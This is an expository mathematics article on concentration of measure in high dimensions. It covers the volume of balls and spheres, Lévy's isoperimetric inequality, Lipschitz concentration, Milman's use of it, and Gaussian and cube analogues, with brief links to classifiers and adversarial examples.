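# Concentration of measure in high-dimensional spaces and its surprising consequences for learning theory

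## Where the volume of a high-dimensional ball and sphere lies

Concentration of measure is a property of many probability distributions in high-dimensional spaces. Where it holds, almost all the probability lies close to any set that has probability at least one half, and any quantity that varies slowly from point to point has nearly the same value almost everywhere. The first example, on the sphere, goes back to Paul Lévy. Vitali Milman developed the general idea in the early 1970s for problems in geometry, and probability theory has relied on it since.

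Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn from data, encounters this property because its objects have hundreds, thousands or billions of dimensions. As a result, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, random points are nearly equidistant, and a classifier that rarely errs can still have an error close to almost every input. These facts contradict intuition from two and three dimensions. Whether they hold for real data and trained models depends on the theorems' assumptions. The simplest case that shows those assumptions at work is a ball and its surface, where the results take only a few lines of calculation.

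### Points in many dimensions

A point x in n-dimensional space is a list of n numbers (x₁, …, xₙ), called its coordinates. By the Pythagorean theorem, its length ‖x‖ is √(x₁² + … + xₙ²). The unit ball is the set of points of length at most 1, and the unit sphere is its surface, the set of points of length exactly 1.

Even ordinary data can have a large dimension n. A small image of 28 × 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions (Tang, 2024, *Machine Learning*, lecture slides), and a three-minute video clip of modest resolution has more than 2 billion pixel values (Musco, 2019, *compsci 514*).

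Three objects from machine learning recur below. A classifier is a function that takes a point in a high-dimensional space, such as an image, and returns a label. An embedding is a point whose coordinates a model uses to represent a word, sentence or picture. A weight vector is a point whose coordinates are the numbers that training adjusts. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each coordinate of the input x by the matching coordinate of its weight vector w, adds the products to get the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, and labels the input by the sign of the sum. In a large neural network, the weight vector has billions of coordinates.

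### Uniform measure, and how to sample from it

The uniform measure μ gives a precise meaning to "most" of a sphere. For each set A on the sphere, μ(A) is the fraction of the total area that lies in A, which is also the probability that a random point lands in A when equal areas are equally likely. Rotating A does not change μ(A), and μ is the only probability measure on the sphere with that property.

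Picking each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 and rescaling the result to length 1 does not draw a point from μ. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) explain in *Mathematics of Data Science* that a square extends further towards its corners than towards the midpoints of its sides, so too many points end up in the corner directions. In the plane, the corner directions are twice as likely as the side directions. Discarding every point outside the ball before rescaling removes the bias, and in three dimensions this rejects only about half the draws. But in high dimensions the ball fills a tiny fraction of the cube around it, so the method keeps one draw in 400 for n = 10 and fewer than one in 10^1186 for n = 1000.

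The method that works starts from the Gaussian (or normal) distribution, the bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Draw n independent Gaussian numbers, call the list g, and divide g by its length. *A simple algorithm for uniform sampling on the surface of a hypersphere* (2022) credits this method to Muller and describes it as the easiest and most efficient in current use, before offering a faster one that avoids logarithms and trigonometric functions. The reason it works is a fact about the density of g. Multiplying n bell curves together gives

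(2π)^(−n/2) · e^(−‖g‖²/2),

which depends on the length of g and on nothing else. No direction is more likely than another, so g/‖g‖ follows the uniform measure exactly. This is also a convenient tool for proofs, since the coordinates of g are independent and those of a point on the sphere are not.

### The thin shell

Scaling a body in n dimensions by a factor r multiplies its volume by r^n, because each dimension contributes one factor of r. A ball of radius 1 − t therefore has a fraction (1 − t)^n of the unit ball's volume, and the surrounding shell of thickness t has the rest.

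When t = 0.01 and n = 3, the inner ball contains 0.99³, or about 97%, of the volume, and the outer 1% of the radius contains about 3%. When n = 1000, the inner ball contains 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, and the shell contains 99.996%. Bandeira and colleagues compare this to peeling an orange. In three dimensions most of the orange is left after peeling, but in a thousand dimensions even a very thin peel removes nearly all of it.

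A shell whose thickness is a few multiples of 1/n is enough to hold nearly all the volume. Since 1 − t ≤ e^(−t), the inner ball of radius 1 − t holds at most e^(−nt) of the volume. Vershynin (2025) takes t = 5/n in an exercise in *High-Dimensional Probability*, which leaves less than e^(−5), or 0.7%, inside. The average distance of a random point in the ball from the centre is n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 in three dimensions and 0.999 for n = 1000.

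The scaling argument works just as well for other shapes, such as a cube. The surface of a ball, however, is a single sphere, so in high dimensions a random point in the ball is almost the same as a random point on the sphere, and a calculation for one usually works for the other.

### The length of a Gaussian vector

The Gaussian vector g concentrates in a thin shell, even though its distribution has no boundary and its density is highest at the origin.

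The squared length, g₁² + … + gₙ², is a sum of n independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). Near n, a change of √(2n) in the squared length changes the length by about √(2n)/(2√n) = 1/√2. The length is therefore close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 that does not grow with n.

A second derivation shows where the pile-up at the origin went. The density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), while the sphere of radius r has area proportional to r^(n−1). The chance of finding g at distance r is proportional to the product,

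r^(n−1) · e^(−r²/2).

For a standard Gaussian in n dimensions, the density of the distance r from the origin has logarithm (n − 1) ln r − r²/2, up to a constant. This peaks at r = √(n − 1), where its second derivative is −2 for every n. The logarithm of a bell curve with variance σ² has second derivative −1/σ², so the matching variance is 1/2. For n = 1000, the Gaussian density is about 10^217 times higher at the origin than at distance √n, but samples almost never land near the origin because there is so little volume there. Tang compares the high-dimensional Gaussian to a soap bubble.

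For n = 1000 the typical length is 31.6, give or take 0.7. Bandeira and colleagues give the bound that, for t below 1, the probability that ‖g‖²/n differs from 1 by t or more is at most 2e^(−nt²/8). With t = 0.2, this means the length lies between 28.3 and 34.6 with probability at least 98.7%. A sharper inequality by Laurent and Massart, stated in the same book, narrows the range to between 29.3 and 33.9 for the same probability. Both bounds are conservative. The true probability of a deviation of t = 0.2 or more is about one in 75,000. Vershynin proves a more general version that covers other vectors with independent, light-tailed coordinates. It shows the form of the bound but leaves a constant unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate numerical ranges like these.

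Since g has a uniformly random direction and a nearly fixed length, the Gaussian distribution in n dimensions is roughly the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius √n. Much of what follows relies on substituting one for the other.

### The equator

Any point on the unit sphere can serve as the north pole. The equator is the set of points on the sphere perpendicular to the pole, and a band around the equator is the set of points whose height above or below it is at most ε. Because μ does not change under rotation, we can assume the pole points along the first coordinate axis, so the height of a point x is x₁.

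On the unit sphere, the squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so that average is 1/n. Since the height x₁ has mean 0, its standard deviation is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for n = 3 and 0.032 for n = 1000. Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance, then shows that at most 1/(nε²) of the sphere lies outside the band |x₁| ≤ ε. For n = 1000 and ε = 0.1, at least 90% lies inside.

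The exact answer takes a little geometry. The slice of the sphere at height x is itself a sphere, with one dimension fewer and radius √(1 − x²). Its size is proportional to (1 − x²)^((n−2)/2). The surface slopes there, which contributes a further factor 1/√(1 − x²), and the density of the height is proportional to

(1 − x²)^((n−3)/2),

the formula that Bradford (2021) gives in *Some limiting distributions of random variables arising from high-dimensional processes*. For n = 3 the exponent is zero. Every height between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and the band of height ±0.1 holds exactly 10% of the sphere. For n = 1000 the exponent is 498.5, the density at height 0.1 is already down to 0.7% of its value at the equator, and the band holds about 99.8%.

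For small x, 1 − x² is close to e^(−x²), so for large n the density is close to e^(−nx²/2), a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. The Gaussian sampling method gives the same result more quickly. The height is g₁/‖g‖, and ‖g‖ is usually close to √n, so the height is close to g₁/√n. Vershynin makes this rigorous by treating the event that ‖g‖ is far from √n separately and showing that its probability goes to zero.

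How good is the approximation at a given n? Diaconis and Freedman (1987), in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory*, supplied a bound, which Johnson (2018) restates in *Entropy and a generalisation of "Poincare's Observation*. Multiply the first k coordinates of a random point by √n. The probability that they land in any particular set then differs from the Gaussian value by at most 2(k + 3)/(n − k − 3). One coordinate in 1000 dimensions gives 0.008. That is small, but five times larger than the 0.0015 of the sphere that lies outside the ±0.1 band, so from this theorem alone one could conclude only that the band holds at least 99.0%. The actual error at that point is about 0.00003. For n = 10 the formula gives 1.33, a vacuous bound, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1. (The Gaussian limit often goes by Poincaré's name. Diaconis and Freedman thought the credit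 belonged to Borel, and Johnson traces the observation further back, to Mehler.)

When the question is about rare events, a direct bound is better. A spherical cap is the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut, here the part above height ε. Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, bounds its measure in a few lines, for ε up to 1/√2:

1. Join every point of the cap to the centre of the ball. The result is a cone with a rounded end, and its share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the surface.
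2. That cone fits inside a smaller ball, of radius √(1 − ε²).
3. By the scaling rule, the smaller ball has (1 − ε²)^(n/2) of the volume of the unit ball, which is at most e^(−nε²/2).

With n = 1000 and ε = 0.1, each cap has measure at most 0.7%, so the band holds at least 98.6%. In three dimensions, the same formula gives an upper bound of 98.5% for a cap that actually covers 45% of the sphere. The bound is useful only when nε² is well above 1. In any statement of this kind, the relevant distance is a few multiples of 1/√n, so a dimension of 100 is not yet large if the distance is 0.1.

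| n | Ball volume in the outer 1% of the radius | Gaussian length, mean and standard deviation | Sphere within ±0.1 of an equator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 1.60 and 0.67 | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.08 and 0.70 | 23% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.98 and 0.71 | 68% |
| 1000 | 99.996% | 31.61 and 0.71 | 99.8% |

If a linear classifier's weight vector points at the north pole, the equator is the boundary between its two labels. So for n = 1000, nearly every random point on the sphere lies within about 0.1 of that boundary, though the sphere's diameter is 2. Lévy's result extends this from the equator to the edge of any set that covers half the sphere.

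Solid balls behave the same way, and Ball gives an example using the ball of volume 1. Its radius grows with the dimension n, roughly as √(n/17), and is about 7.7 for n = 1000. Yet in every high dimension, about 96% of its volume lies within distance 1/2 of a flat slice through the centre.

### Near every equator at once

The choice of pole was arbitrary, so for any pole, the band around its equator holds 99.8% of the sphere when n = 1000. Similarly, almost all of the solid ball's volume lies near any given central slice, and almost all of it also lies near the surface. Musco's slides present these two claims as an apparent contradiction, because all the central slices meet at the centre, so volume near each of them would seem to lie near the centre too.

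Each band holds almost every point of the sphere, but most points lie outside at least one band. This is possible because each band leaves out 0.15% of the sphere, and different bands leave out different points. With just the 1000 bands whose poles lie along the coordinate axes, a random point falls outside 1000 × 0.0015, or about 1.5, bands on average. If falling outside one band were independent of falling outside another, the chance of lying in all 1000 would be about 0.9985^1000, a little over 0.2. These events are not quite independent, because the squares of the coordinates must add up to 1, but the effect is slight. About four in five random points therefore have at least one coordinate larger than 0.1 in absolute value, which puts them outside at least one of the 1000 bands.

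Slightly wider bands fix this failure. At ±0.13, each band leaves out so little of the sphere that about 96% of points lie in all 1000 bands at once. Most points on the sphere are therefore close to every coordinate equator, which seems to bring back the puzzle of why they are not near the centre.

A point can be near all 1000 equators without being near the centre, because the 1000 slabs intersect in a cube whose corners are far from the centre. With half-width 0.1, the cube's faces are 0.1 from the centre, but its corners are 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.2 away, well outside the unit ball. A typical point on the sphere has small coordinates, around 0.03 in size, but their squares are about 0.001 each, and a thousand of them add up to 1. In three dimensions, the corners of the same cube would be only 0.17 from the centre, so a point near all three equators would also be near the centre.

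A point that is near the equator for every choice of pole must be near the centre, as intuition suggests, but almost none of the ball's volume is there. No point on the sphere lies in all the equatorial bands, since each point has height 1 when it is itself the pole. In the solid ball, the points within 0.1 of every central slice form a ball of radius 0.1, which for n = 1000 holds a fraction 10^(−1000) of the volume.

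## Why almost every point on a sphere is close to any set covering half of it

A set covering half the sphere can be a half-sphere, a checkerboard of small patches, a group of thin stripes, or a shape with no simple description. In high dimensions, a half-sphere expanded slightly covers nearly the whole sphere, which is why most of the sphere's area lies near the equator. Paul Lévy's theorem implies that the same is true of every set covering half the sphere, because none grows more slowly than the half-sphere when expanded by the same distance.

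### Caps grow least

The ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, is the set of all points on the sphere within distance ε of A. Distance here is geodesic, the length of the shortest path along the surface. On the unit sphere, it equals the angle between the two points in radians. Straight-line distance is slightly smaller (0.09996 for a geodesic distance of 0.1), so any lower bound on the size of A_ε also holds when ε is measured in straight-line distance.

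Lévy's isoperimetric inequality compares sets of equal measure. Let A be any set on the sphere, and let C be a spherical cap with μ(C) = μ(A). Then for every ε > 0,

μ(A_ε) ≥ μ(C_ε).

The name comes from the older problem of finding the shape with the least surface for a given volume. The two problems are linked because expanding a shape by a very small distance ε adds a layer whose volume is roughly the boundary's area times ε, so the shape with the least boundary grows least. In ordinary space that shape is a ball, and on the sphere it is a cap. Ball notes that the spherical statement looks innocuous but is much harder to prove than the one in ordinary space.

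Schechtman (1999), in *Concentration, results and applications*, sketches a proof by Baernstein and Taylor. They cut the sphere in two through its centre and call one half the upper half. If A contains a lower point but not its mirror image in the upper half, they replace the point with the image. This keeps the measure of A the same and never makes its ε-expansion larger, for any ε. Among all sets with the same measure as A and expansions no larger than A's, let B be one that overlaps the cap C the most. If B were not C, some patch of B would lie outside C and some patch of C outside B. Cutting the sphere halfway between the two patches and repeating the replacement would move part of the first patch into the second. This would increase the overlap, which is impossible because B already has the largest overlap. So B is the cap, and the cap's expansions are no larger than A's.

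Sources date the theorem differently. Ledoux, in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, dates Lévy's result to 1919 and lists the exact isoperimetric theorem under Erhard Schmidt, 1948. *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019), a Portuguese textbook on learning theory, gives 1922. The dates may differ because, according to Schechtman, Lévy stated the inequality but only sketched a proof.

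### The bound for half the sphere

If A has measure at least one half, its expansion is at least as large as that of a half-sphere H. The part of the sphere that H_ε leaves out is a cap around the opposite pole, containing every point at height above sin ε. Slicing this cap by angle gives its exact measure,

∫ cos^(n−2) θ dθ from ε to π/2, divided by twice the same integral from 0 to π/2.

Andrews (2010), in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry*, bounds the first integral with the inequality cos θ ≤ e^(−θ²/2), which turns it into the tail of a bell curve. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, a paper on small changes that mislead classifiers, state the result as

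μ(A_ε) ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

For n = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −4.995 and the subtracted term is 0.0042, so at least about 99.6% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of any set A that covers half of it. In three dimensions, the same formula gives a lower bound of only 38%, which is less than the 50% that A itself covers.

The exponent differs between sources. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, quote the formula from a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman, where n appears in the exponent but the sphere lies in n + 2 dimensions. In the notation used here that makes the exponent n − 2, not n − 1. The version with n − 1 is still true, because Aubrun and colleagues proved a stronger bound for every n > 2:

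μ(A_ε) ≥ 1 − ½ · e^(−nε²/2).

This one gives the correct value of one half at ε = 0. The table gives the share of the sphere within 0.1 of a set that covers half of it. The exact figures are for the half-sphere, and they are minimums for any other set that covers half the sphere.

| n | Half-sphere, exact | Bound with √(π/8) | Bound of Aubrun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 38% | 51% |
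| 10 | 61% | 40% | 52% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% | 70% |
| 1000 | 99.92% | 99.57% | 99.66% |

The size of ε relative to 1/√n is again what matters. At ε = 3/√n, the bound of Aubrun and colleagues implies that at most 0.56% of the sphere lies farther than ε from a set covering half of it, in any dimension above two. In a million dimensions, 3/√n is 0.003.

If A covers exactly half the sphere, so does its complement, and for n = 1000 all but 0.7% of points lie within 0.1 of both. Any path from one set to the other crosses the boundary between them, so those points are also within 0.1 of the boundary. Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, calls this boundary a "non-linear equator" and points out that for any set with measure between 1/10 and 9/10, most of the sphere lies within a distance of order 1/√n of the set's boundary.

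### A proof by midpoints

Most applications need only a weaker inequality of the same form as the exact theorem, with a smaller constant in the exponent, and its proof is short enough to give in full. The version below is close to one that Schechtman credits to Arias-de-Reyna, Ball and Villa, who found a more direct proof of a result that Gromov and Milman published in *Generalization of the spherical isoperimetric inequality to the uniformly convex Banach spaces* (1985).

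Let A have measure at least one half, let ε be at most 1, and let B be the set of points whose straight-line distance from A is more than ε. We want to show that B has tiny measure.

If a is a point in A and b is a point in B, both have length 1, and the squared length of their midpoint is 1 − ‖a − b‖²/4, which is less than 1 − ε²/4. So the midpoint lies strictly inside the ball, and with ε = 0.2 its length is below 0.995.

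The next step compares volumes, so this bound must also hold for solid sets. Joining every point of A and of B to the centre of the ball gives two solid cones. As with the cone over a cap, their shares of the ball's volume are μ(A) and μ(B). A midpoint between the two cones has the form (sa + tb)/2, with s and t between 0 and 1. Its length is a convex function of s and t, so it is greatest when each is 0 or 1. If both are 1, this is the midpoint from before, and otherwise the length is at most ½. All the midpoints therefore lie in a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4).

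The last result the proof needs is the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, from 1887. For any two sets S and T in n-dimensional space, the set of midpoints between a point of S and a point of T has volume at least √(vol(S) · vol(T)). This is easy to check for two boxes with parallel edges of lengths aᵢ and bᵢ. The midpoints form a box with edges of length (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2, each at least √(aᵢbᵢ), and multiplying these lengths gives the inequality. Klartag's notes include the general proof, which approximates both sets by collections of boxes and cuts them apart one at a time.

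Applied to the two cones, the inequality gives

√(μ(A) · μ(B)) ≤ (1 − ε²/4)^(n/2) ≤ e^(−nε²/8).

Squaring both sides and using μ(A) ≥ ½ leaves

μ(B) ≤ 2 · e^(−nε²/4).

For ε = 0.2, B has measure below 0.01% when n = 1000, but when n = 3 the bound is 1.94, which is vacuous because a measure can't exceed 1. The dimension matters only because it determines how volume scales with radius. A ball of radius 0.995 has 98.5% of the unit ball's volume in three dimensions and about 0.7% in a thousand. If two cones each filled a sizeable share of the unit ball, the midpoints between them would also fill a sizeable share, but in a thousand dimensions the smaller ball containing those midpoints has too little volume.

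The simpler proof gives only half the exponent. At n = 1000 and ε = 0.1, its upper bound on the measure of B is 16%, while the true maximum is 0.08%. But the only property of the sphere it needs is that the midpoint of two distant points lies well inside the ball, and Gromov and Milman's result covers other round bodies with this property. *Concentration of Measure Phenomena for Quantum States on a Higher Dimensional Equator* (2026) uses the same step, with the radius of the inner ball rounded up to 1 − ε²/8.

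### Smooth functions are nearly constant

The theorem about sets has an equivalent form for functions, which most applications use. A function f on the sphere is Lipschitz with constant L, or L-Lipschitz, if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L times the distance between x and y for every pair of points. The height x₁ and the distance from x to any fixed set are both 1-Lipschitz.

Let f be 1-Lipschitz and let M be its median, a number such that f is at most M on at least half the sphere and at least M on at least half. The set A where f ≤ M has measure at least one half. A point within distance t of A has a value of at most M + t, because f can't rise by more than the distance travelled. By the bound of Aubrun and colleagues, values above M + t therefore occur on at most ½ · e^(−nt²/2) of the sphere. The same argument from the other side limits values below M − t, and together

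μ(|f − M| > t) ≤ e^(−nt²/2).

For n = 1000, every 1-Lipschitz function on the sphere is within 0.1 of its median on at least 99.3% of the points. Such a function can still vary by as much as 2, the straight-line distance between opposite points, as height does between the poles. But random points almost never land where the function is far from its median.

The function statement also implies the set statement. Suppose A covers half the sphere, and let f(x) be the distance from x to A. This function is 1-Lipschitz with median 0, so it is small at almost every point, which means almost every point is close to A.

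For a 1-Lipschitz function f on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all the values lie within a few multiples of 1/√n of the median. Ordinarily a median is a poor guide to individual cases. Most people, for example, earn something quite different from their country's median income. Klartag illustrates the result for the sphere with five random points. For n = 1000, the bound above shows that the values of f at all five lie within 0.1 of the median with probability at least 96%.

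The mean can replace the median. Integrating the bound over t shows that the average of |f − M| over the sphere is at most √(π/(2n)), or about 0.04 for n = 1000, so the mean and the median differ by at most that much. Aubrun and colleagues prove the inequality with the mean in place of the median, with no loss in the constant, for every n > 2.

For a general Lipschitz constant L, the exponent becomes −nt²/(2L²), and the typical deviation is a few multiples of L/√n. With n = 1000 and L = 30, L/√n is about 0.95, so the bound allows substantial variation. A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so the bound does not apply to it. For example, the function that equals 1 on the upper half-sphere and 0 on the lower takes both values equally often in every dimension. A classifier's label jumps between values in the same way.

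A function may still concentrate if it is steep in a few places. Klartag gives the Poincaré inequality on the sphere, which bounds the variance of f by the average of its squared slope, divided by n − 1. If the average squared slope is 1 and n = 1000, the standard deviation is at most 0.032, even if f is very steep in a small region. For the height, the inequality is an equality. Controlling only the average slope gives a weaker guarantee, because a bound on the variance limits large deviations much less tightly than e^(−nt²/2) does.

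### From Lévy to Milman

According to Schechtman, Lévy himself had noticed the consequence for functions. Émile Borel observed a related fact earlier, in 1914, when he interpreted the law of large numbers geometrically. When n is large, almost all the volume of the n-dimensional cube with coordinates between −1 and 1 lies close, relative to √n, to the flat slice through its centre perpendicular to the main diagonal. Ledoux lists this among the first observations of concentration of measure.

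About fifty years after Lévy's work, Vitali Milman used it to give a new proof of a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky, whose original proof was complicated. Dvoretzky had shown that every convex body in n dimensions that is symmetric about its centre, such as a cube, has a fairly high-dimensional slice through the centre that is almost an ellipsoid. Ledoux dates Milman's proof to 1970, and it appeared in print in 1971.

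The proof picks the slice at random. After a suitable stretching, the body contains the unit ball, and the task is to find a slice that is almost perfectly round. To each direction θ, assign the reciprocal of the distance from the centre to the body's surface in that direction. This is a 1-Lipschitz function on the sphere, so by Lévy's inequality it is close to its mean for almost every direction. A slice is round if the function is nearly constant over all the directions in it. Ball's lectures go through the rest of the argument:

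1. Choose a finite set of directions in a k-dimensional slice so that every other direction in the slice is close to one of them. A number of the form (constant)^k is enough.
2. Turn the slice at random. Each chosen direction is then a uniformly random point on the big sphere, and the probability that its value is far from the mean is exponentially small.
3. Add up these probabilities. If the total is below 1, some position of the slice works for all the chosen directions at once, and the Lipschitz property takes care of the directions between them.

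The total stays below 1 as long as k is at most a constant times nm², where m is the function's mean over the sphere. Combined with a lower bound on m, this shows that every symmetric convex body has nearly round slices of dimension about log n. For the cube, log n is the highest possible order. The n-dimensional octahedron, which is the set where |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1, has nearly round slices of dimension proportional to n.

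Ledoux calls this proof the "real birth" of measure concentration. Lévy's inequality had been known for decades, but Milman used it to prove the existence of objects that nobody knew how to construct. He also encouraged the search for similar inequalities in other spaces. Lehec (2022), in *Concentration de la mesure et convexité en grande dimension*, attributes the theorem about caps to Lévy and its consequence for sets of measure one half to Milman. Milman himself traced the idea back to Lévy in a 1988 essay on Lévy's heritage.

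### Sets much smaller than half

Caps are extremal for sets of every measure, so the theorem also applies to a set A with a tiny measure δ. Expanding A once increases its measure from δ to one half, and expanding it again increases its measure to nearly 1.

For the first step, compare A with a cap of measure δ. The height of a random point is close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap of measure δ starts at a height of about

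Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Expanding the cap by roughly this distance brings its edge to the equator, where it covers half the sphere. By Lévy's inequality, A covers at least half after the same expansion.

Suppose δ is one in a million and n = 3072, the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour picture. Then Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is 4.75, √n is 55.4, and the expansion needed is about 0.086. In three dimensions, a cap of measure δ has a radius of 0.002 and would have to expand by 1.57, nearly the full quarter-circle from the pole to the equator.

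The Gaussian approximation may be inaccurate this far from the centre. Diaconis and Freedman's bound on its error is 0.0026 for this n, which is too large to be useful for an event with probability 0.000001. Integrating the exact density instead gives a height of 0.0857.

The first step also follows from the bound for half the sphere alone. Suppose A_s, the expansion of A by a distance s, covered less than half. Its complement would then cover more than half, so expanding the complement by s would leave out at most ½ · e^(−ns²/2). But no point of A is within s of that complement, so A lies entirely in the part left out, and δ is at most ½ · e^(−ns²/2). With δ = 0.000001 and n = 3072, this is impossible once s exceeds 0.0925, which is only about 8% larger than the distance the exact argument gives.

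The second step starts from the expanded set, which covers at least half the sphere. In 3072 dimensions, expanding a half-sphere by 0.056 covers 99.9% of the sphere. The two expansions total about 0.142, so 99.9% of the sphere lies within 0.142 of any set that holds a millionth of it. The midpoint proof gives a similar result in a single step. Before its last line, it shows that μ(A) · μ(B) ≤ e^(−nε²/4) for any A, and setting μ(A) to a millionth and μ(B) to 0.1% gives ε = 0.164.

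The distance depends only weakly on δ. Making the set a million times smaller, from δ = 10^-6 to δ = 10^-12, increases the first step from 0.086 to 0.127. The dimension has a stronger effect, because quadrupling n halves all these distances. This is partly a matter of scale. On a sphere of radius √n, where a typical coordinate has size about 1 in any dimension, the distances are √n times longer, which cancels the dependence on n when n is large. The first step for δ = 10^-6 is then about 4.75, the same as for the Gaussian distribution.

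### A nearby point that is hard to find

Lévy's inequality bounds the distance to A from a typical point but not from the exceptional points, some of which may be far away. For example, the pole opposite a half-sphere is 1.57 from it in every dimension. The inequality also does not give the direction of the nearest point, and a random direction is almost always wrong.

Suppose someone starts at a random point on the sphere and takes a step of fixed length in a random direction. By symmetry, the end point is also uniformly distributed, so it lies in A with probability exactly δ, whatever the shape of A or the length of the step. If A has measure one in a million, random steps land in A one time in a million on average, as often as new points picked at random, even though almost every point on the sphere is within 0.142 of A.

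When A is a cap, a random step from a typical starting point is far less likely to land in A than that average suggests. Let n = 3072 again, let A be the cap of measure one in a million, and start on the equator. A step of length 0.15 is long enough to reach the cap, whose edge is 0.086 away. The step ends at height sin(0.15) · u₁, where u is its direction and u₁ is the component of u towards the pole. It enters the cap only if u₁ is at least 0.57, but u₁ is typically about 0.018 for a random direction. By Ball's bound on the measure of a cap, e^(−nε²/2) at height ε, the probability is below 10^(−216). Nearly all the successful steps in the average of one in a million come from starting points much closer to the cap than the equator is.

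The shape of A matters a great deal here, although the distance bound doesn't depend on it. If A consists of tiny specks scattered evenly over the sphere, a random step from almost any point hits it about one time in a million. *An Isoperimetric Result on High-Dimensional Spheres* (2018) is about how much of A lies within a given distance of a typical point. This amount is again approximately smallest when A is a cap.

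Finding the nearby point efficiently takes some information about where A is. For the cap, the height x₁ is enough, because following its slope uphill leads to the pole. From the equator, this path enters the cap after a distance of 0.086. When A is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, adding random noise corresponds to the random step, and a search that uses the classifier's gradient corresponds to the uphill path.

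## Which probability distributions concentrate as the sphere does

Lévy's inequality applies to the uniform distribution on a sphere, which data rarely follow. Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on solid cubes, and a large family of other distributions concentrate in a similar way, but some simple distributions in a thousand dimensions do not concentrate at all.

### The concentration function

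Let μ be any probability distribution on n-dimensional space, and let A_ε be the set of points within straight-line distance ε of a set A. For α between 0 and 1, let h(α, ε) be the smallest measure that A_ε can have when A has measure at least α. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) call h the concentration function in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. The traditional definition fixes α at one half. On the sphere, caps attain the minimum for every α.

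A value of h(½, ε) close to 1 is surprising only if ε is small relative to the scale of the distribution, because multiplying every coordinate by 10 also multiplies the necessary ε by 10. The natural measure of scale is the typical length, which is the typical distance of a random point from the mean. A distribution concentrates as the sphere does when expanding any set of measure ½ by much less than the typical length gives a set of nearly full measure.

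### The Gaussian inequality

For the standard Gaussian distribution, half-spaces take the place of caps. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson in 1974, and Christer Borell in 1975, proved that no set of measure α grows more slowly than a half-space of measure α, which gives the exact value

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

A set of measure one half therefore grows to at least 84% at ε = 1, 97.7% at ε = 2 and 99.87% at ε = 3. For a set of measure 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so it grows to at least Φ(−1.33), or 9.2%, at ε = 1.

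The formula does not depend on the dimension n. In one dimension, it gives the familiar fact that few values of a bell curve lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. In 1000 dimensions, an expansion of 3 still covers 99.87% of the probability, although it is less than a tenth of the typical length, which is √1000, or about 31.6.

The Gaussian inequality follows from Lévy's by a limiting argument:

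1. Take a sphere of radius √m in m dimensions, with m much larger than n. The first n coordinates of a random point on it are then nearly independent standard Gaussians.
2. Let A be a set in n dimensions with Gaussian measure α. The points of the big sphere whose first n coordinates lie in A form a set B of measure close to α.
3. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance. So if a point of the sphere is within ε of B, its first n coordinates are within ε of A, and A_ε has at least the measure of B_ε.
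4. By Lévy's inequality, B_ε is at least as large as the expansion of a cap of the same measure. The height on this sphere is nearly a standard Gaussian, so expanding the cap by ε moves its edge from Φ⁻¹(α) to Φ⁻¹(α) + ε.

As on the sphere, the statement about sets has a version for functions. A 1-Lipschitz function of a standard Gaussian vector differs from its median by more than t with probability at most e^(−t²/2), in any dimension. The length ‖g‖ is one such function, and its standard deviation of 0.71 illustrates this bound.

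### Independent coordinates

A random point in the solid cube with side 1 has independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1. To produce one from a Gaussian vector, replace each coordinate gᵢ by Φ(gᵢ). The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. An expansion by ε in the cube therefore covers at least as much as an expansion by 2.5ε does in the Gaussian:

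h(α, ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + √(2π) · ε).

If a set fills half the cube, at least 99.4% of the cube lies within distance ε = 1 of it. This is trivial in one dimension, where the cube is an interval of length 1. In 1000 dimensions, opposite corners are 31.6 apart and a random point is about 9.1 from the centre, so a distance of 1 is short.

The same argument works for any Lipschitz map, with 2.5 replaced by one over its Lipschitz constant. Power (2026), in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*, a survey, collects this rule and others like it. Most of them concern the Poincaré inequality, which for a general distribution reads

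Var(f) ≤ C_P · E‖∇f‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient of f and the Poincaré constant C_P is the smallest number that works for every f. If no finite number works, the distribution does not satisfy the inequality.

Each 1-Lipschitz function f has slope at most 1, so its standard deviation is at most √C_P. An exponential-moment bound in Power's survey, combined with Markov's inequality, implies that f differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most (32/9) · e^(−t/√C_P). This is weaker than the Gaussian rate e^(−t²/2), but no better rate is possible in general, because the exponential distribution, with density e^(−x) for x > 0, has C_P = 4 and its tail decays only exponentially. A stronger condition, the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, does give Gaussian tails, and it holds for the Gaussian but not for the exponential distribution.

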